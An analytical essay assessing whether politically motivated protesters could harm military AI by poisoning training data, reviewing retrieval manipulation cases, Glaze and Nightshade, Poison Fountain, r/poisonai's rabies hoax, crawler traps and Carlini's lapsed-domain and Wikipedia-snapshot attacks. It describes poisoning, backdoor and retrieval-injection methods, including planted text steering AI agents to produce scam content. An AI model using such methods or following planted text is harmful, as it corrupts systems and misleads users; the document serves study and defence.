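# Politically motivated poisoning of training data as a risk to military AI systems

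## Training-data poisoning and the claim that protesters could use it against military AI

Training-data poisoning means deliberately placing material in an AI model's training data to change what the model learns. The attacker does not need to break into anyone's computers. Hershkovitz (2026) explains in *Data Poisoning Primer*, written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, that corrupting the training examples can be enough and that the resulting system may appear to work normally in ordinary use.

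Training-data poisoning was long a concern mostly for security researchers. It has become a political matter because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn largely from text that anyone can publish, and armed forces now use versions of the same commercial models that the public uses. People who object to military AI could protest by corrupting the public web text it learns from, each contributing a little. Some writers already see poisoning as a form of protest. Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026) compares it to hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls and farm workers breaking machinery.

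Whether the tactic could work depends first on how a model is built and which parts of that process outsiders can influence.

### How developers build a language model

Assembling training data begins with crawlers, programs that automatically collect web pages in enormous numbers. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of these pages. It supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training set, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). Outsiders have the most opportunity to influence the data at this stage, because anyone can put up a website and many existing pages accept contributions from visitors. However, they cannot decide which pages the crawler visits.

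Next, the developer turns the pages into plain text and discards much of it. Software strips out menus and boilerplate, simple rules remove pages that are too short or too repetitive, and a classifier scores the remainder for quality. Some developers also filter on political grounds. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which documents a multilingual model, describes removing web domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites. Outsiders have no direct control over whether their text gets through these steps.

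Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses the remaining text. The model processes this text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The model learns patterns from the whole collection rather than storing the pages to look up later. When training ends, the weights stay the same until the developer trains the model again.

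A pretrained model is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers, then reward it for the kind of answer that human raters prefer. These datasets are far smaller than the web crawl, so each example counts for more. Hershkovitz therefore treats them as easier to influence, but this is true only for someone who has access to them. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) says that a web page can carry poison into pretraining, while attacks on later stages require access that ordinary web users lack. Outside contractors supply some post-training data, and an attacker might infiltrate one, but *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that researchers have studied the practicality of this much less. The claim about scattered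 protesters concerns people with blogs, who lack the access that a contractor's employee would have.

Finally, the developer releases the model, often with web search. When a user asks a question, the product looks up pages and gives them to the model along with the question, and the model uses them to write an answer. This gives outsiders a second way to influence answers, because a page can affect an answer even if the model was not trained on it.

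### Degradation, false beliefs and backdoors

Poisoners can have different aims. One is general degradation, which makes a model worse for all its users. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes this as an attack on "availability" because people no longer get reliable service. For example, a coding assistant might make more mistakes because its training data contained faulty programs. Poison Fountain, a protest project described by Landymore (2026) in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, aims to cause this kind of degradation.

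False-belief poisoning makes a model assert or favour a particular claim, and can leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged. In a harmless test of this, Graf and colleagues trained small models on data containing traces of text that favoured one of two car makers, Citroën and Renault. They then checked which name the models rated as more likely in otherwise identical sentences, and found a shift towards the favoured brand. Someone asking such a model about unrelated topics would have no reason to suspect the bias.

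A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular feature, the trigger, is present in the input. Hershkovitz gives the example of a camera that recognises people and vehicles correctly unless one of them carries a certain small sticker, in which case it classes what it sees as a safe object. Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor because testers rarely happen on the trigger. But in its survey of attacks on predictive systems, NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input. Getting the trigger in front of the finished system is a serious obstacle if the system belongs to an army and strangers cannot type into it.

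### Poisoned training or manipulated search

Much of what the press reports as poisoning is retrieval manipulation, in which someone plants web content that an already trained AI system looks up and repeats. This does not change the model.

In the best-known example, from early 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on a personal website that ranked Germain first among technology journalists at competitive hot-dog eating, citing a nonexistent championship. Within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating the claim, as Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. The security writer Bruce Schneier introduced the story in Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) by remarking that creating a website is all it takes to poison training data.

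The heading is almost certainly wrong, because the chatbots had found the page by searching. Nobody crawls the web, filters the result, trains a model and releases it overnight. When a Business Insider journalist later published a rival claim to the title, the AI kept naming Germain. He attributed this mainly to the original story having more pages behind it in search results, which also suggests that the AI was relying on search.

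The speed of the effect is a good first test of whether a false answer came from retrieval or training. If the answer appears within hours or days of the page going up, the cause is retrieval. If it appears only in a new model trained after the page went up, training is a possible explanation. A second test is to ask again with web search turned off. The false answer should disappear if it came from a retrieved page and remain if it is stored in the weights.

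A false answer that persists with search turned off does not prove poisoning, because models also produce falsehoods that nobody planted. An answer without a link may still have come from a search, because chatbots sometimes use a page without citing it. The same page can also influence answers both ways, first by appearing in search results and later by being included in training data.

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) measured retrieval manipulation and explicitly excluded training-time poisoning. The researchers set up 56 "data voids", topics on which the web holds little reliable material, published one page for each, and put questions to three chatbots that search the web. The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers. Only about a quarter of the planted content that the chatbots used or cited came with a warning. This is a large effect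 for a single page per topic, but it depends on users asking about a subject on which almost nothing else exists, in terms that the attacker has already introduced to them.

Confusing the two routes has had larger consequences in the case of the Pravda network. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) is typical of the coverage. The term "LLM grooming" stuck, and it covered both seeding training data and getting pages into the search engines that chatbots use.

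Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, revisited the question using 13 prompts and four chatbots, which gave 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported the disinformation, and 8% cited Pravda sites. Almost all the citations came from prompts about obscure details that mainstream outlets had not covered, as one would expect if the chatbots were searching and finding nothing better. The study is small, and they call it preliminary. They also did not compare answers with search on and off, so they cannot rule out that the models had also learned from some Pravda text in training, but the burden of proof is on anyone who claims this happened. Hershkovitz writes that the operation "successfully poisons AI training data", but the evidence offered is that Wikipedia contains Pravda links and that chatbots gave no warning about the network's content. Neither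 shows that a model learned anything from that content.

AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) makes the same mistake. It leads with DuckDuckGo's AI search summary stating that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries draw on search results, so retrieval is again a likelier explanation than poisoned training data.

A military operator can stop retrieval manipulation by turning off search or blocking the page, and a model on a closed network can't search the open web at all. But a change in the model's weights is present wherever the model is installed, including on a closed network.

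### How protesters differ from other poisoners

Poisoning is politically motivated when the people doing it want to obstruct or change what an institution does, rather than make money. It is distributed when many people respond to a shared call without anyone assigning them work. Poison Fountain fits both descriptions. It asks website owners to join in, and its declared aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Its stated grievance is that such systems threaten the human species. A campaign against military AI would be harder to carry out because its target would be narrower.

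Marketers want customers quickly. Germain cites a study of "best product" questions in which, in about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a blog post where a company ranked itself first. This is retrieval manipulation, and it suits marketers because they can check the next day whether it worked. Criminals who poison training data, in Hershkovitz's account, want to profit quietly, for instance by making a fraud-detection model let certain transactions pass. They need the attack to be precise and to go unnoticed, whereas a protester may be delighted if everybody notices it.

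States can have any of these aims and far more resources. The Pravda network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, a volume that no loose group of volunteers is likely to match by hand. A state can also wait for years, and may have intelligence services that can reach data that never appears on the web. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* argues that the United States could covertly corrupt an adversary's training data so that enemy drones misidentify American equipment. That plan requires knowledge of a specific military system and access to its data, both of which protesters would normally lack.

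Protesters' advantages are very low costs and, if people take part, their numbers. Hershkovitz credits "low-resource actors" with little more than cheap manipulation of open data sources. Protesters also have to recruit in public, where developers can read the appeal, whereas a state or a criminal gang can keep its plans secret. Someone who posts corrupted text will probably never learn whether a crawler collected it, let alone whether it changed a model.

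### The claim as five premises

Put carefully, the claim that scattered protesters could harm military AI by poisoning training data requires all of the following.

1. **Enough people are willing to poison.** AdNews reports that a Reddit group devoted to data poisoning gathered 46,000 followers in its first months. Following a group is free, and says little about how many members ever publish anything.
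2. **Their material reaches the training data.** It has to get past the crawler, the conversion to plain text and the filters.
3. **It changes the finished model.** The effect has to be large enough to matter, and to survive post-training.
4. **The change harms the military customer in particular.** A model that gets worse for everyone also gets worse for bystanders. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* raises the possibility of damage to systems in hospitals and banks.
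5. **It is not caught in time.** Developers may find the poisoned data before training or the odd behaviour after it, and a military buyer may run tests of its own.

These are links in a chain, so their probabilities multiply. Graf and colleagues use the same reasoning inside the second premise alone: they multiply the chance that an outsider can place text on a page by the chance that the text survives extraction, and then by the chance that it survives filtering. For the whole claim,

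P(claim) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1–3) × P(5 | 1–4),

where each term is the probability of a premise given that the earlier ones hold. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every term were 50%. The claim would then have a probability of about 3%. Even at 80% each it would come to only 33%.

Each premise has to be judged given the others, because they affect one another. A campaign with more participants is more likely to get some material through, but it is also easier to spot. All five premises must also hold for the same kind of poisoning in the same model. Evidence that a false belief about car brands can survive post-training does not support a plan that requires a backdoor. Similarly, showing that one plan fails does not rule out the others, so each kind of poisoning needs its own assessment.

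A strong result on a single premise therefore changes the total much less than headlines suggest. The most popular example at the moment is the finding by Souly and colleagues that about 250 documents can install a backdoor. Stuff applies that number to "AI models of any size", and *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) presents the finding as a reason for businesses to worry. It is a real result about the third premise, but the experiment assumed the second, that an attacker could already alter the training data, and it did not test whether a backdoor would ever be triggered inside a military system.

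## Image tools that artists use against AI training

Since 2023, visual artists have had free software that alters their pictures to interfere with AI training. Researchers have tested it more thoroughly than any other tool for this kind of protest. The two main programs, Glaze and Nightshade, come from a University of Chicago laboratory led by the computer scientists Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng. The programs' history is the best evidence so far about the first premise, that enough people are willing to take part.

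The idea came from artists. The laboratory had already made Fawkes, which alters photographs of faces to hinder facial recognition, and in 2022 the Belgian illustrator Kim Van Deun wrote to ask whether it could be used on art. It could not, but she told the researchers about an online meeting of artists worried about AI imitations of their work, and Zhao attended. According to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025), the concept artist Karla Ortiz wished at the meeting for a tool that would make an image generator produce bananas when someone typed her name. The laboratory released Glaze about four months later.

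### What Glaze and Nightshade do to a picture

An image generator learns from pictures paired with captions, then produces new pictures from written descriptions. Glaze and Nightshade both make small changes to a picture before the artist posts it, and a model that trains on the altered picture learns something false. People see little difference, although the changes are more visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds.

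Glaze causes a model to misread an artist's style. Artists worry that someone will fine-tune an image generator on their work, which means training an existing model a little further on a small set of examples, so that it can produce new pictures in their style. In University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine*, Zhao gives the example of Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy artist whose name users of the image generator Midjourney type up to 150,000 times a month. *Glaze* (2023), the paper that introduced the tool, reports that a model trained on glazed pictures produces work in a recognisably different style from the artist's. The Glaze website gives the example of a realistic charcoal portrait that, once glazed, a model might treat as a modern abstract painting. Glaze disrupts one person's attempt at imitation but doesn't affect the generator that everyone else uses, and it offers little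 or no protection for styles that the generator has already learned, such as Van Gogh's.

Nightshade, released in early 2024, instead alters a picture so that a model misidentifies what it shows. A picture of a cat, for example, might look like a chair to the model. If enough such pictures enter the training data, anyone who asks the model for a cat will get a chair. This poisons the training data of a shared model, which is much closer to what a protester against military AI would want.

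Nightshade's makers complained that AI companies could ignore artists' opt-out requests without consequence. In a statement quoted by MediaNama (2024), they said the tool's purpose was "not to break models" but to make training on unlicensed work more expensive. A company that found the altered pictures too troublesome could leave them out or pay for unaltered ones.

### The Nightshade experiments

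Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) argued in *Nightshade* that an attacker can corrupt a single concept in a large image generator by poisoning a small part of its training set. The model may learn from billions of pictures, but usually only thousands show any particular concept, and the attacker has to outweigh only those. Large generators had seemed too big to poison because earlier attacks typically needed poison to make up close to 20% of the training set, which is infeasible for a set that large.

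The researchers tested the idea on four models. They trained one, a small generator, from scratch on a million captioned pictures. They took three existing models, Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd, and trained them further on 100,000 more pictures with the poison mixed in. Fewer than 100 poisoned pictures could control what SDXL, then the newest version of Stable Diffusion, produced for a chosen concept.

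The damage also spread to related concepts. Poisoning "dog" distorted the model's pictures of puppies and wolves, and poisoning "fantasy art" affected its pictures of dragons. With 100 poisoned pictures for a concept, the attack on SDXL succeeded about 85% of the time for that concept, roughly three-quarters of the time for the most closely related concepts, and only around 5% of the time for unrelated ones. But when Shan and colleagues attacked hundreds of concepts in the same model, its pictures of untargeted concepts got worse too. Zhao has told an audience that by 500 poisoned prompts the model is useless for anything except random pixels.

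These results overturned the assumption that only an enormous amount of poison could matter, but they are weaker evidence about commercial models. A hundred poisoned pictures make up 0.1% of a dataset of 100,000 but a far smaller share of one with billions, and the smaller dataset also has fewer clean pictures of the concept to counteract them. The experiments on the larger models therefore resemble a company updating an existing generator with a modest batch of new data. Only the small generator was trained from scratch on a poisoned dataset, and that dataset was tiny by commercial standards. The researchers also added the poison to the training data themselves, so the experiments don't show how much would get there from artists' websites.

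Shan and colleagues tried several kinds of filter that developers might use on their training data and found none that dealt with Nightshade reliably, a conclusion that held for about two years.

### Detecting and removing the protection

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that detects and cleans pictures altered with Glaze and Nightshade. Anyone can download these tools, so the researchers could make as many altered pictures as they needed and use them to learn what traces the tools leave. The system checks a picture for these traces, identifies what the tool changed and restores something close to the original.

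The system correctly flagged 99.98% of Nightshade pictures. At that rate, about 200 out of a million would slip through, scattered across whatever subjects the artists had drawn. It raised no false alarms on clean pictures, so a developer can run such a filter over an entire collection without throwing away good data. The system also worked on Glaze and other protection programs, and a single trained version could recognise several of them.

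These laboratory results apply to particular versions of the tools, and a redesigned Nightshade might escape detection for a while. But once it was released, AI developers could train a new detector on the pictures it produced. The Glaze team keeps its source code private to make attacks harder, but this is of limited help because the finished pictures are enough to train a detector. Any protest tool released to the public has this weakness, because the developers it targets can download it too.

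Artists can still get what they want when a company detects a Nightshade picture. If the company discards the picture, it stays out of the training data, as the artist intended. The artist loses only if the company removes the poison and trains on the picture anyway, whereas someone trying to damage the model fails in both cases.

*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary AI image models can defeat this general type of protection, so an attacker may not need a purpose-built system like LightShed. It also warns that the problem may grow as those models improve. Changes that are nearly invisible to people can still be easy for software to find. Martin, Chan and Ma examined the changes that Glaze and Nightshade make, and how detectable they are, in a 2026 workshop paper, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Training-Time Image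 Protection in Diffusion Models*.

The makers of the tools have never promised permanent protection. The Glaze website says that a future algorithm could overcome today's techniques and leave already protected art exposed. The Glaze team responded in detail to two attacks that came before LightShed, both listed on the website. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran the code for IMPRESS, a removal method published by other researchers, and reported several limitations in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*. In a note on the website, the team agreed that a 2024 attack by Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr had a significant impact on the first version of Glaze and some impact on the second, but said that it often badly degraded the artwork. The team then released an update to resist it.

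The two groups also disagreed about whether such tools should exist. According to the Glaze team, its critics think imperfect protection is worse than none. The team replied that virus scanners and spam filters are imperfect too, and people are right to use them. It expects artists to update the software and protect their pictures again after each new attack. This is a fair answer for pictures that nobody has copied yet. But unlike virus scanner updates, these updates can't help with copies that a company has already collected, because the company can keep them until someone finds a way to remove the protection.

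### Commercial image models and military systems

There is no public evidence that Glaze or Nightshade has harmed a commercial image generator. Researchers have shown successful attacks only on copies they trained themselves. The lack of reports does not prove that nothing happened, because a company might keep quiet about a damaged model or fail to notice that it draws one obscure object badly. But large-scale damage would be hard to hide. In March 2025, about a year after Nightshade came out, OpenAI gave ChatGPT an image mode whose imitations of the Japanese animation house Studio Ghibli went viral, according to the LightShed team's website. This suggests that a year of Nightshade had not stopped a leading company from building a very capable image generator, though it is not a fair test of Glaze, which was never much use for famous styles.

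Even a proven success against such a company would be weak evidence of a risk to military AI, because few military systems depend on image generators. An army might use one to illustrate a briefing, but if a poisoned model produced the wrong picture, someone would ask for another. Armed forces mostly want classifiers, which identify what a drone or satellite picture shows by sorting it into a category. Someone at Zhao's talk asked whether Nightshade could interfere with classifiers and was told that it could not do so at all.

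The Pentagon has in fact helped to pay for this research. DARPA, its agency for advanced research, funded part of the work on Nightshade.

### How many people use the tools

The tools have been popular. Nightshade had 250,000 downloads in its first five days. In 2024, Fu reported 3.75 million downloads of Glaze in an article for the University of Chicago's computer science department. By March 2025, Chicago magazine was reporting more than 5 million downloads for Glaze and more than 2 million for Nightshade. The University of Chicago has since reported over 13 million combined downloads, from more than 160 countries.

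It is hard to say how many artists these downloads represent. Someone who installs each new version is counted several times, and some downloads must come from people who were merely curious. But artists who use WebGlaze, an online version for phones and weaker computers, don't need to download anything. The figures also don't show how many altered pictures are on the web, which matters more for poisoning. A user may have protected anything from a single sketch to a whole portfolio, and the desktop version of Glaze sends no artwork back to its makers, so they cannot count the altered pictures directly.

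Survey evidence is consistent with the download figures. In 2023 the University of Chicago reported that over 90% of artists who saw the results of Glaze said they were willing to use it on work they posted. These artists were only stating an intention, and they had an obvious stake in the matter. It is more telling that quite a few chose the strongest setting, accepting visible changes to their pictures for better protection. Many had already started taking work down or posting only low-resolution copies, even though this made it harder to find jobs.

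People may not use these tools only to protect themselves. Glaze gives an artist some protection straight away, while Nightshade needs many people's pictures to have much effect on a model. Yet by March 2025 Nightshade had averaged roughly 150,000 downloads a month since its release, compared with about 200,000 for Glaze.

Nightshade's users were altering their own pictures, in a dispute about their livelihoods, with free software that did the difficult part. They could also feel within their rights, since nobody had asked their permission to train on their work. The tools can be worth using even if they have no effect on a model. Scientific American describes an artist called Zakuga who found some peace of mind in them, though experts warned that they were not a long-term solution.

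This strongly supports a limited version of the first premise, that large numbers of people will use an easy tool to protect their own work. A campaign against military AI could offer an equally easy tool, but most of its supporters would have no work of their own at stake, so they would have to publish corrupted material purely for a political cause.

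## Text campaigns and crawler traps

Two campaigns that began in January 2026 ask people to publish corrupted text even if they have no work of their own to protect. Poison Fountain asks website owners to feed faulty material to AI companies' crawlers. The Reddit group r/poisonai invites anyone to post false stories in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. Only r/poisonai has had a publicly documented success, which did not involve training data.

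### Poison Fountain

The technology news site The Register first reported on Poison Fountain, and Futurism covered it soon afterwards. The organisers are anonymous. An unnamed insider told The Register that they work for major US AI companies. If so, they may know a lot about how those companies collect and clean their data. But an employee who could alter a training set directly would have little need to recruit volunteers with websites, so the public appeal suggests that the organisers lack such access or mainly want attention.

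Much as with Nightshade, the project's organisers do the difficult part. Volunteers don't have to write anything, because the project provides crawlers with a "practically endless stream" of computer code containing logic errors and other bugs. Sabotaging code makes some sense, since programming is one of the main uses of language models. However, code is also easier to check automatically than most text, because a developer can run a program and see whether it works.

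According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, Poison Fountain was encouraged by research showing that small amounts of malicious data can be enough to poison a model. The best-known result of this kind, the 250-document finding by Souly and colleagues, is about backdoors. A model can learn a backdoor from few examples partly because the trigger is rare or absent in ordinary data, so nothing there contradicts it. Buggy code has to compete with all the working code in the training set. The finding therefore gives little support to a campaign that aims to degrade models generally.

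The number of website owners who have joined is unknown. Futurism left open how widely the method would spread and whether AI companies could easily filter the material out. Even wide participation would not show that the campaign had worked. The clearest proof would come from training two otherwise identical models, one with the material and one without, and comparing how well they program. For a commercial model, only the company that built it could do this.

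### How the rabies story spread

Anyone with a Reddit account can take part in r/poisonai, which is largely an inside joke. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* cites a typical post, which says US regulators have ruled that vanilla soy lattes are legally three-bean soup. The article put the group's membership at 45,000. AdNews reported 46,000 in August, two months after the group's most famous success, so worldwide publicity seems to have brought in few new members.

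One of the group's favourite stories was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. A later version claimed that Vance had bitten Donald Trump and that Trump had died on 7 June 2026. The website WKNA49 then ran the story as news. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) describes WKNA49 as a fake news site that appears to run largely on AI, though Tom's Guide took it for an official news channel. By 25 June, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which puts AI-written answers above search results, was showing users the false claim that Trump was dead.

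It is not clear how much the group's thousands of members contributed to the answer. Tom's Guide traces it directly to Reddit, but according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), Search Assist cited the WKNA49 article and an ABC News report, unrelated to Trump, about an Ohio man who really had died of rabies. The joke was recognizable as one on Reddit, but the WKNA49 article made it look like news, and the ABC report made it look better supported. The Reddit posts might not have been enough to produce the answer without the WKNA49 article.

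DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked", corrected the answer and promised updates. The protest was against the companies that build AI, but it embarrassed a company that had been courting people who dislike AI. Dellinger (2026) points out in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* that the company had launched a "No AI" browser extension earlier that month. DuckDuckGo's AI features run on models from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, none of which had to fix anything.

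### Why the models had not learned the story

The false answer appeared at most 18 days after the supposed death, which suggests that it came from retrieval. DuckDuckGo also says on its help pages that Search Assist scans the web and writes a short answer from what it finds.

Dellinger lists five models for DuckDuckGo's AI tools. Three of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral Small 3 and gpt-oss-120b, came out in 2025, before r/poisonai existed, so their training data cannot have included anything from it.

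A model in this position has little means of catching the error. Its training data cannot show whether a politician died last week, and it is given search results so that they will override what it learned earlier. Clive Robinson, a reader of Schneier on Security, reported in a comment there that he had planted a false claim, partly to test whether retrieved text would take precedence over a model's weights, and that it did. His account is anecdotal but consistent with this explanation. Like the pages that Guerra and colleagues planted, invented breaking news exploits a data void.

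Several accounts of the incident blur this distinction. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, attributes the incident to "poisoned training or input data". A count of real-world training-data poisoning based on such entries would wrongly include this case.

The posts could still enter the training data of later models, but those models would also learn from the news coverage, which explains that the story was a hoax and where it came from. A successful prank is unusually likely to attract corrections, and a developer who has read about r/poisonai can leave the group out. Robbie Fordyce of Monash University told AdNews that one group's poisoning does not make the rest of Reddit useless to AI companies. Fordyce thinks they will tolerate some of it to get the site's grammar,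 vocabulary and jargon.

### Reddit's response

Reddit had not closed r/poisonai when AdNews wrote about it in August. A spokesperson told AdNews about the company's general work against spam, bots and inauthentic content, saying that recent improvements were blocking 23 million spam views a day and had caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments. In the published remarks, the spokesperson gave no reason for leaving the group open.

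The rules may explain this. The policy that the spokesperson cited forbids AI-generated content that is meant to mislead people about real events or is passed off as human. A person who writes an absurd story by hand, in a group whose name announces its purpose, may not be breaking that rule. Commercial spam is also a more pressing problem for Reddit. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes a campaign against marketers, who threaten the site's reputation as a place where people share honest opinions. The group r/poisonai is less of a threat to that reputation because people don't go there for honest opinions.

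### The same trick without a protest

Marketers have been at least as quick as protesters to exploit AI search. Moderators of Reddit's biohacking group complained that sellers of peptides and hormone therapies were secretly posting there so that chatbots would pick up their claims, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. Fordyce considers this functionally the same as what the poison groups do, and says that whether to call it poisoning or a brand campaign depends on one's perspective. Marketers' posts are harder to spot than a story about a rabid vice president, though, because they have to be believable to sell anything.

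Researchers at Cornell University found that just 13 words on a site such as Reddit, Wikipedia or Quora could make AI agents produce spam or scam content "pretty consistently", as quoted in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. Two of the researchers, Hal Triedman and Tingwei Zhang, discussed the work on 404 Media's podcast.

The number 13 and the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues measure different things. The Cornell snippet was in text that the AI system had just retrieved. A system answering a question reads a handful of pages, so one sentence can be a noticeable part of them, whereas in pretraining it would be one among many billions. The Cornell team also worked in a sandbox, a closed test environment, so that it could study the effect without misleading the public. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens once a system has retrieved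 a snippet than of how often a stranger's post would survive moderators and be retrieved.

Thomas Germain's hot-dog championship was a live demonstration, and it also worked through search. The case of Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath, a cat in a top hat who speaks Cantonese, very probably did too. *AI poisoning* (Wilkowski, 2026), a Polish overview, reports that Google's AI Overviews were still presenting the cat's biography as fact in February. AI Overviews, like Search Assist, are summaries that accompany search results.

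All the successful efforts in this section, whether by protesters, a journalist, marketers or scientists, manipulated retrieval. None is evidence that planted text changed a trained model. Poison Fountain is the only effort here aimed directly at training, and its effect is unknown.

### Traps that waste a crawler's time

Some website owners use a different tool against AI companies, the crawler trap. They usually complain that crawlers ignore robots.txt, the file in which a site lists the pages it doesn't want automated visitors to access, and request so many pages that the site slows down or costs more to run. A crawler trap is a set of automatically generated pages that link mainly to one another, so a crawler that follows every link can spend a long time there without collecting anything useful.

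Nepenthes, which an anonymous programmer released in January 2025, serves its endless pages slowly to tie up crawlers for longer. An optional feature fills the pages with computer-generated babble, which the programmer hopes will harm models that train on it, but babble is relatively easy for a quality filter to recognise. Because Nepenthes cannot distinguish AI crawlers from those of search engines, its creator warns that a site using it will probably disappear from search results.

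Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up a large share of the world's websites, introduced AI Labyrinth two months later. Its customers only need to switch it on. AI writes the maze pages, but Cloudflare based them on real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation. Cloudflare also uses the trap to identify bots. A human visitor is unlikely to go several pages deep into machine-written text, so any visitor that does is probably a crawler, and Cloudflare can add it to its blocklists.

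Trap owners want crawlers to leave and stay away, which is close to the opposite of what a poisoner wants. A poisoner needs the crawler to collect the material and the developer to train on it. Site owners succeed when a company learns to avoid their traps, just as artists succeed when a company discards their Nightshade pictures. Traps may raise the cost of gathering data, but their wide use is not evidence that many people are trying to corrupt models. AI Labyrinth, which requires the least effort from its users, is not designed to corrupt models at all.

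### Motives and military customers

The people behind these efforts want different things. Poison Fountain's organisers cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton to support their fears about machine intelligence. The insider argued that nobody can now stop a technology that has spread around the world, and concluded that "what's left is weapons". Members of r/poisonai mostly seem to enjoy making AI look gullible. Others hope that unreliable models will discourage companies from scraping creative work or building ever larger systems, a motive that TechRadar describes with some sympathy. Website owners want to stop crawlers from overloading their servers.

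Wilkowski doubts that poisoning is resistance at all, arguing that it is easy to show that AI systems have limits but hard to see how doing so opposes the exploitation of creative work or the flood of machine-made text. The rabies story supports this view. It showed that an AI search tool would repeat nonsense, and the company responded by repairing the tool.

Military use is not prominent among these motives. The Poison Fountain statements that Futurism quotes are about machine intelligence as a whole and do not single out armies or their suppliers.

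People who object to particular military contracts have used more direct methods. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google did not renew the contract, but the Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers. In 2025 Microsoft faced staff protests and a call to boycott its Xbox games business over its work for the Israeli military. That September, after the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers, the company cut off the unit's access to some services. When OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon in early 2026, a boycott of ChatGPT gained support and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's robotics work, resigned.

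These methods had mixed results, but they all put pressure on a company that could respond. Google knew what its employees wanted and could satisfy them by dropping Maven. Poisoning is a worse bargaining tool because a company may not notice the damage or may blame it on something else, and protesters cannot remove corrupted text from a trained model if the company gives in. Nightshade at least left companies an obvious way to avoid the harm. A campaign against military AI would need to offer something similar, such as a promise to stop poisoning new pages once a contract was cancelled. Scattered volunteers with no central leadership would find that promise hard to keep.

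One attraction of poisoning is that, unlike letters and resignations, it is open to people who don't work for the company. They can boycott its products, but many have never paid for them, and an army's contract may be worth far more than their subscriptions. Posting false text takes almost no effort and can feel to them like doing something. The size of r/poisonai suggests that many people find the idea appealing, at least while it is funny and doesn't require years of effort.

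## Whether planted material reaches the training data

People can publish as much corrupted text as they like, but the second premise requires a developer to train on it. For years, hundreds of papers assumed that an attacker could alter the training data and measured only the damage. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could get anything into the data.

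### Web sources that change after collection

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" describes two weaknesses, both of which exist because web content can change after somebody has checked it. The first affects image datasets published as lists of web addresses with captions. Maintainers publish links instead of pictures for reasons of cost, privacy and copyright, so each developer has to download the pictures separately, perhaps years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy one and put different pictures at the old addresses.

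In 2023, an attacker could have spent $60 on lapsed domains and gained control of 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions. The researchers bought some lapsed domains themselves, served no pictures from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The researchers also tested the effect of poisoning on a private copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten target labels, they replaced 1,000 pictures whose captions contained that label with copies of one unrelated picture. The trained model then gave the wrong label to six of the ten unrelated pictures. Unlike Nightshade, this attack worked on a model that classifies pictures, which is closer to what armed forces want. But each success made the model wrong about only one particular picture, not a whole category such as tanks.

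The second weakness is in the snapshots that Wikipedia releases regularly and developers train on. A snapshot keeps any vandalism present when an article was copied, even if an editor removed it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but estimated that an attacker could exploit the predictable pattern of copying to get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%. They thought such high rates unlikely in practice because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusers.

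Researchers looked for signs that someone had already bought lapsed domains to poison a dataset, and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements in place of the original pictures.

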